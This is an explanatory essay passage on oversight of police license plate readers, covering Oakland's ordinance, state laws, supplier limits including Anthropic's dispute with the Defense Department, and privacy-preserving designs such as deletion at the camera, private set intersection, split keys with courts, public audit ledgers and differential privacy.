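Someone has to check whether police follow the rules. Under Oakland's surveillance ordinance, police need the city council's approval for new surveillance equipment and for a policy on using it, and the Privacy Advisory Commission reviews both first. Police must then report every year on how they used the equipment. Most of what the public knows about Oakland's 638 million license plate reads comes from these reports.

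Council approval works best before a city buys surveillance technology. Afterwards, the council has to take away a tool that detectives use every day, and it can't recall records it has already shared. An Oklahoma city council kept its cameras but limited nationwide data sharing and cut retention to seven days. The ACLU of Oklahoma called these changes "good first steps" but noted that other agencies had already received much of the data.

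State governments can set a common standard, but it may not change much without penalties. *Rhode Island has new rules for Flock cameras* (Wright, 2026) reports that the state's governor proposed statewide rules in October 2026 that are voluntary for now. Virginia has a binding law, but agencies across the state have reportedly failed to comply with it.

Washington gives outsiders more to check by requiring agencies to register their systems with the attorney general, keep search logs for two years, and publish their camera locations and annual figures for reads, alerts, stops and arrests. But each agency still audits its own searches, and the law doesn't require an outsider to compare the log with the case files, so a busy department could comply by skimming the log. The annual figures may also be of little use for detecting individual abuse.

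If a city no longer trusts its police or its supplier, it can cancel the contract, as hundreds of Flock's customers have. Cancelling ends the city's own data collection as well as the misuse. But it achieves little if the city then hires a competitor, and homeowners' associations and shops can keep their cameras whatever the council decides. Officials may not know which cameras are on their roads. Smalley reports that St Lucie County, Florida, discovered 14 Flock cameras for which it had issued no permits.

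### Limits that suppliers set

A supplier can change the rules for thousands of police departments with one software update. In August 2026, after the stalking cases became public, Flock announced reforms that included a suggested retention period of seven days and audits by police departments. The Institute for Justice (2026) called this "window dressing". Departments can still keep plate reads longer, and the institute said its lawsuit against Norfolk had shown that auditors there lacked the staff to review searches properly. It also noted that the reforms didn't mention warrants.

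Defaults matter because many customers never change them. A seven-day default would hide Ana's Thursday routine from any department that left the setting alone. But Flock is paid by police, who can switch to a competitor if the limits become inconvenient, and it can remove those limits in a later update. Washington's law is stronger because it makes some of these default limits mandatory.

A dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested whether a supplier can keep limits on how its product is used when the customer objects. Anthropic's contract with the department, worth up to $200 million, prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

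Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argued that the law hadn't caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and that it wouldn't let a company dictate its operational decisions.

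Two people who disagree about whether mass surveillance is legal could both be right if they mean different things by surveillance. Tapping every American's phone would be illegal, but buying location data from a broker and using a model to analyse it is mostly legal, so a promise to obey the law doesn't rule it out.

The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of military contracts. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, declined to suspend a related designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

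OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. After criticism, it added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with commercially bought data. The added wording is close to the limit Anthropic had sought, and it covers aggregation and analysis, which most American plate-reader laws barely address.

Still, a contract binds only the two sides that sign it. They can amend it without asking anyone else, and the people whose records the model processes generally can't enforce it. The department's objection also has some merit. In a democracy, elected officials should normally decide what the government may do, and few people would want a software company to choose which lawful investigations to allow. Congress could decide whether agencies may buy and analyse such records without a warrant, and any limit would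 then apply whichever company supplied the model.

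## Technical safeguards

The police chief in Georgia broke existing rules when he looked up his ex-girlfriend's car, but the system still returned results. Laws and policies can only forbid such a search, while engineers can sometimes design a system that makes it impossible or ensures that it leaves evidence for others to find.

### Deleting reads at the camera

The simplest such design stores the hot list, the list of plates police are looking for, inside the plate reader. Police send every camera a copy and update it through the day. When a car passes, the software checks its plate against the list. If there is no match, the software erases both the text and the picture before the next car arrives, so only matches leave the camera.

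Oakland would still get all its alerts but would delete the other 99.8% of its reads within seconds. Nobody could look up where Ana was last Thursday, search for cars that drove to the border and back, or share her reads with another state. A hacker who broke in wouldn't find those reads either. South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras already worked much like this when Ed Bridges sued the force. An officer could still stalk someone by adding her plate to the hot list, but he would learn only where she went from then on, and colleagues could see the entry.

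The design gives up retrospective search. Oakland's detectives couldn't have traced the robbers who switched plates, and innocent suspects would lose records that might clear them. The cameras would also miss some stolen cars. If a thief takes a car at 2 a.m. and the owner notices at 7 a.m., the cameras will have already deleted the night's sightings. A city could close this gap by letting each camera hold reads for 12 hours and check them against new entries on the list. In Oakland, that would leave about 875,000 reads on the cameras at any time, instead of 53 million in a database.

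Police have a more basic objection: an alert requires a plate number. When a crime has no suspect, they have no plate to list and must start from the cars that were at the scene, which only stored reads can show. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that location data from a whole area can help solve hard cases, though it noted some uncertainty about how often this works. The designs below mostly try to meet this objection by storing records in a form that hides most of them from the police.

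### Why hashing doesn't hide a plate

A city could store a hash of each license plate instead of the plate itself and call its database anonymous. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters that looks random. The same plate always gives the same string, and no known formula turns the string back into the plate.

There are so few possible license plates that anyone with the database can hash every one and see which strings match, without needing a formula to reverse the hash. The table uses two speeds. The first is a billion plates a second, which is realistic for a good graphics card and a common hash function, and the second is a million plates a second.

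| Type of plate | Possible plates | At a billion a second | At a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digit, three letters and three digits, as on many California cars | 176 million | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Any seven letters and digits | 78 billion | 78 seconds | 22 hours |
| Any eight letters and digits | 2.8 trillion | 47 minutes | 33 days |

A deliberately slow hash function makes it slower to try every plate, but police looking for Ana can hash her plate alone and search for the result. Her plate also produces the same string every time, so her twelve reads reveal a home, a bakery and a clinic even if nobody reverses the hash.

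Hashing license plate numbers with a secret key stops people without the key from identifying plates by hashing every possible number. Whoever holds the key can still do this, so drivers are hardly better off if the police hold it.

*Data Protection Law and Multi-Party Computation* (Treiber, Müllmann and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar criticism of a European system that lets police forces check whether they hold records on the same person. The system seems to convert personal details into fixed bit patterns, which behave like hashes, so a force that receives a query can still infer things about someone who isn't in its own files.

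### Comparing two lists without showing them

Police may want to keep a hot list of license plates secret, while a camera operator may not want to hand over its plate reads. Private set intersection lets them find the plates that appear on both lists without revealing the rest. One method encrypts each plate with both parties' keys, which can be applied in either order.

In this toy version, plates are numbers below 23. Each side locks a number by raising it to a secret power, dividing the result by 23 and keeping the remainder. The police's secret power is 3 and the operator's is 5. The police are looking for plates 5 and 7. The operator has recorded plates 5, 2 and 12, and 12 is Ana's.

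1. Police lock their two plates. 5 × 5 × 5 is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, and plate 7 becomes 21. They send 10 and 21 to the operator.
2. The operator locks these numbers again with its own power and returns the results in the same order.
3. The operator locks its own three reads and sends them to the police.
4. Police lock those again and return them in the same order.
5. Both sides compare the numbers that now have two locks.

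| Plate | Whose list | After one lock | After both locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Police | 10 | 19 |
| 7 | Police | 21 | 14 |
| 5 | Operator | 20 | 19 |
| 2 | Operator | 9 | 16 |
| 12 (Ana) | Operator | 18 | 13 |

The number 19 appears on both lists. Police know it came from their plate 5, and the operator knows which of its reads produced it. The method works because raising a number to the power 3 and then 5 gives the same result as 5 and then 3. Police see Ana's plate only as 18 and 13, and they can't recover 12 without the operator's secret power. With numbers this small, police could try every power in a minute, so real systems may use numbers hundreds of digits long.

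Police can't test guesses on their own, as they could with hashes. They would have to put each guess on the hot list and repeat the exchange with the operator. The operator needs to limit the length of the list, because if police submitted all 176 million plates in the California format, the overlap would include every such car in the database. The operator still stores all its plate reads in readable form, so the method hides Ana's movements from the police but not from the company, its employees or anyone who hacks it.

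Faces are harder to compare using private set intersection, because two pictures of the same person never produce exactly the same embedding. Uzun, Chung and colleagues extend the method to near matches in *Privacy Preserving Surveillance from Fuzzy Labeled Private Set Intersection*. The person searching learns only the name attached to a matching face, and the database operator learns nothing. A lookalike would still produce a false match.

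*Towards real-time privacy-preserving video surveillance* (Bentafat, Rathore and Bakiras, 2021) describes a prototype in which each camera checks passing plates against an encrypted police hot list. The camera can't decrypt the list, so someone who stole the camera couldn't find out whom police were looking for. It compares each plate with every encrypted entry, then disguises and shuffles the results before sending them to a police server. When the server decrypts the results, a zero means a match and any other number is meaningless. Police receive the picture only after a match.

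With 3,000 plates on the list, the encrypted comparison took 232 milliseconds on a laptop used in place of the camera and 75 milliseconds on the server. That is fast enough for Oakland, where a camera reads a car every 14 seconds on average. But the computation time grows in proportion to the length of the list. At 300,000 plates, each car would take about 23 seconds, and the camera could not keep up.

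The prototype can also allow for one misread character, though it then has to send eight times as much data. The looser match would catch some wanted cars that an exact comparison misses, but it would also flag innocent drivers whose plates differ from a stolen car's by one character, as happened when police stopped Denise Green.

### One phone near three banks

Private set intersection can also find someone whom police can't name. Without using this technique, the FBI investigated a gang called the High Country Bandits by obtaining records of about 150,000 phones that had each been near at least one of three banks when it was robbed. One phone appeared in all three sets of records. The FBI arrested its owner and proved that he was one of the robbers, but it had also collected the numbers of nearly 150,000 other people. Nobody outside the agency seems to know whether it kept those numbers.

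Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed a way to find that one phone without exposing the others. It needs several government agencies, none of which can decrypt the records alone. The same researchers explain the steps in a follow-up, Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*:

1. A shared store holds the phone numbers under one lock from every agency. The locks include random numbers, so the same phone looks different each time it appears, and nobody can follow it through the store.
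2. Each agency in turn removes its own random lock, adds a temporary one without randomness, and passes the list on.
3. Once every agency has done this, the same phone looks the same in all three sets. The agencies can now see that one entry appears three times, but not whose it is.
4. If the overlap is as small as they expected, they unlock those entries and no others. If it is too large, any one agency can delete its temporary key and stop the search.

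The original program took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 records on three computers. The 2016 version took 10.5 minutes because it processed many records at once and ran on better hardware. At that speed, processing the records for three burglaries with 2,000 passing cars each would take less than half a minute.

Segal and colleagues also applied the idea to a suspect's contacts. If each person phones 30 others, about 27,000 people are three calls away from one suspect. Some of these links mean little, since a suspect who orders from a popular pizza restaurant is two calls away from all its other customers. The 2016 program collected 27,000 such contacts in encrypted form in under two minutes. Agencies could then compare them with, for example, the phones near a crime, and decrypt only the matches.

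The original proposal, presented at a USENIX workshop, is based on principles that include limiting the scope of each search and eventually notifying people (USENIX, 2014). The method answers much of the police objection because a detective can find an unknown robber without first choosing a suspect. But it works only if the robber strikes more than once. The Chatrie case involved a single credit union robbery, so police had nothing to compare the 19 phones with. The method also can't distinguish the burglar from the delivery driver who served all three streets, so it would unlock the records of both.

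### Splitting the key between police and a court

One of the agencies in Segal's scheme can be a court instead of a police agency. The data then stays locked until the court supplies its part of the key, which builds the warrant requirement into the system.

A key is a long number that can easily be split into two shares. Suppose the key is 4,831. The court picks 2,970 at random as its share, and the police get the difference, 1,861. Adding the two shares gives the key. If sums start again from zero after 9,999, as on a car's mileage counter, every four-digit key is still equally possible to someone who knows only one share. The police therefore can't work out even the first digit on their own, no matter how much computing power they have.

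Each camera could encrypt its plate reads and keep no readable copy. A separate key for each camera and hour would be better than one key for the whole database, because a judge could release only the key for Ana's streetlight between eight and nine. With a single key, approving one search would unlock everyone's recorded movements. Oakland would need about 209,000 keys a month, which a computer could easily manage.

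*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier, related proposals. Kroll, Felten and Boneh designed a system in which investigators can open data only when the law authorises it. Bates and colleagues proposed encrypting a second copy of every wiretap so that only courts and other auditors could open it and later compare it with what police recorded.

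Splitting a key between police and a court means police must request access, but it doesn't ensure that the court reviews each request carefully. A judge facing hundreds of requests a day might approve them all. Someone must also be available at night for emergencies, such as a missing child. A city could give a duty officer an emergency share of the key, but the officer could misuse it.

### A log that outsiders can check

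Police departments already log their searches, but someone stalked by a police employee may have to request the log from that employee's own department. Frankle and colleagues designed a log that the public could check without learning whom police were investigating. They intended it for the sealed court orders that American investigators use to get data from technology companies. Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies in 2016.

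Everyone involved posts entries to a public ledger that nobody can edit or delete from. One way to build such a ledger is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry would visibly break every later one. The process then runs as follows:

1. A judge approves a request and posts a commitment, a scrambled version of the order that reveals nothing now but that the judge can later open. The judge also posts the date when the secrecy ends.
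2. The agency posts a commitment to the request it sends the company. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces anyone who checks it that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement might be that the email address in the request is the same as the one in a judge's order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, and proves that this matches the order.
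4. When the secrecy ends, anyone can ask the judge to open the order and can check that it is the one behind the original commitment.

The researchers built commitments from an ordinary hash function. As the earlier calculation shows, hashing a number plate on its own would not conceal it, so they added a long random string to each message before hashing it. This prevented anyone from finding the contents by guessing.

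Each proof is 287 bytes. Making one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking the simpler kinds took a few milliseconds. Storing a proof for each of San Jose's 261,711 searches in a year would require only about 75 megabytes.

Courts could also add up the number of orders their judges issue without showing one another their figures. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, 12 appeals courts computed a total in under 20 seconds, and no court saw another judge's number. The public could then learn the total without relying on companies or police to report it honestly.

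Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. With their ledger, the company receiving the forged order would have found no matching commitment from a judge. But if an agency and a company both keep a search off the ledger, nobody else will know about it, and the researchers rely on a judge to notice the omission if the evidence reaches court.

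### Counting cars without following them

Some people who want license plate reads don't need to identify individual drivers. A traffic engineer, for example, may want to know how many cars use Mill Road before nine. But even counts can reveal where someone's car was. If a report lists 412 cars on a road, and a version that leaves out Ana's car lists 411, anyone who sees both knows her car was there.

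Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each count. It guarantees that including or removing any one person changes the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor, written e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy but needs more noise. With ε at 0.5, the factor is about 1.65 and, if each car counts once, the noise moves the total up or down by an average of two. The engineer might see 414 or 409 instead of 412, which makes no difference to the timing of a traffic light. *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (2025) cites research on applying the technique to vehicle data.

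The same noise makes the system useless for finding one person. No setting can keep someone's presence secret and also tell police reliably whether they were there. If a detective asks how many times Ana's car passed between 8:00 and 8:30, the true answer is probably 0 or 1, and noise of about two is larger than the difference. The detective's best guess would be right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Repeating the question would average out the noise, so the system has to limit the total number of questions.

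Differential privacy also protects only what a city publishes. The reads behind the count are as revealing as ever unless the city deletes them.

### Google moves its records onto phones

The clearest deployed example is Google's change to how it stores Location History. Google (2026) told the Supreme Court that by July 2025 it had deleted all the Location History on its servers or moved it onto users' devices. New records also stay on the device. Google says it can therefore no longer answer geofence warrants for this data.

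A geofence warrant works because one company can search all its users' location records at once. Google can no longer do this because it moved location history from its servers to users' phones. Police can still get a warrant to search a suspect's phone, but they need a suspect first, as they did before geofence warrants. The change required no new law. It had a large effect because, as the Supreme Court noted, Google was the only company known to comply with these warrants, although Apple, Uber and others had received them.

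Google tried to narrow the warrants before it made them impossible to answer. It has objected to more than 3,000 since 2022, and police never replied to its letter in over 2,500 of those cases. One warrant covered more than a thousand people attending funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. Another covered large parts of San Francisco for a total of two and a half days.

Police and others warned that without Google's data some cases might go unsolved or take longer, as the journalist Skye Witley reported in December 2023, when Google announced the change. Privacy groups welcomed it, but saw gaps:

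- Google may still collect locations through searches and other apps, and it was unclear whether it could read that data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Location Data Move Will Reshape Geofence Warrant Use* (2023).
- EPIC pointed out that the change was only a company's promise, and that Google had failed to keep promises about location data that it made in 2022.
- Marlow and Granick, of the ACLU, called it a huge win but want a ban on all reverse warrants, including those that ask who typed a particular phrase into a search engine.

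Cities can't simply copy Google's approach. Ana's location record can stay on her phone because the phone makes it, but a license plate record comes from the city's camera, and Ana never has a copy.

### A prototype for police databases

Examples from the police's own systems are much harder to find. New Hampshire's three-minute retention limit comes close to deletion at the camera, but it is a legal requirement. Most American departments rely on passwords, retention settings and logs that they check themselves.

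Treiber and colleagues used feedback from the police in Hamburg to design a system that lets two police forces find people who appear in both their databases. It reveals a person only if the combined records suggest a crime serious enough to justify sharing data. To build this test, the researchers broke 215 offences in German law into 1,478 elements that a computer could check. A person qualified to be a judge would then review every match.

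In a simplified trial with 12 offences and about a million people in each database, the comparison took about 41 minutes and 44 gigabytes of data, which is fast enough for an overnight check. The trial was a proof of concept, and the researchers expected many practical problems before any police force could use the method. They also concluded that German lawmakers would first have to create a legal basis for the comparison.

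### What the designs leave open

Every design that relies on a hot list will search for whoever is on it. Bentafat and colleagues acknowledge that police could add an innocent person to their encrypted list, and that no such system can prevent this because cryptography can't solve the problem. Encryption could even make it worse, since outsiders can't read the list. The Brennan Center notes that homeowners' associations and other private users can also keep their own hot lists and pass what they collect to the police. If an association listed a teenager it disliked, a camera that deletes every record that doesn't match its list would still report each of the teenager's visits.

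A camera that deletes license plate reads may start keeping them after a software update, and drivers couldn't tell by looking at it. An independent inspector could drive known plates past the camera and then search its storage for them, but would have to repeat the test after every update. An update can't bring back reads that the camera has already erased, so deletion protects a driver's past movements much better than future ones.

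None of these designs limits how many people the system checks. London's police scan the same number of faces whether or not they delete the ones that don't match. If every Flock camera immediately deleted the plates that didn't match, the network would still run about two plate checks a day for every person in the United States.
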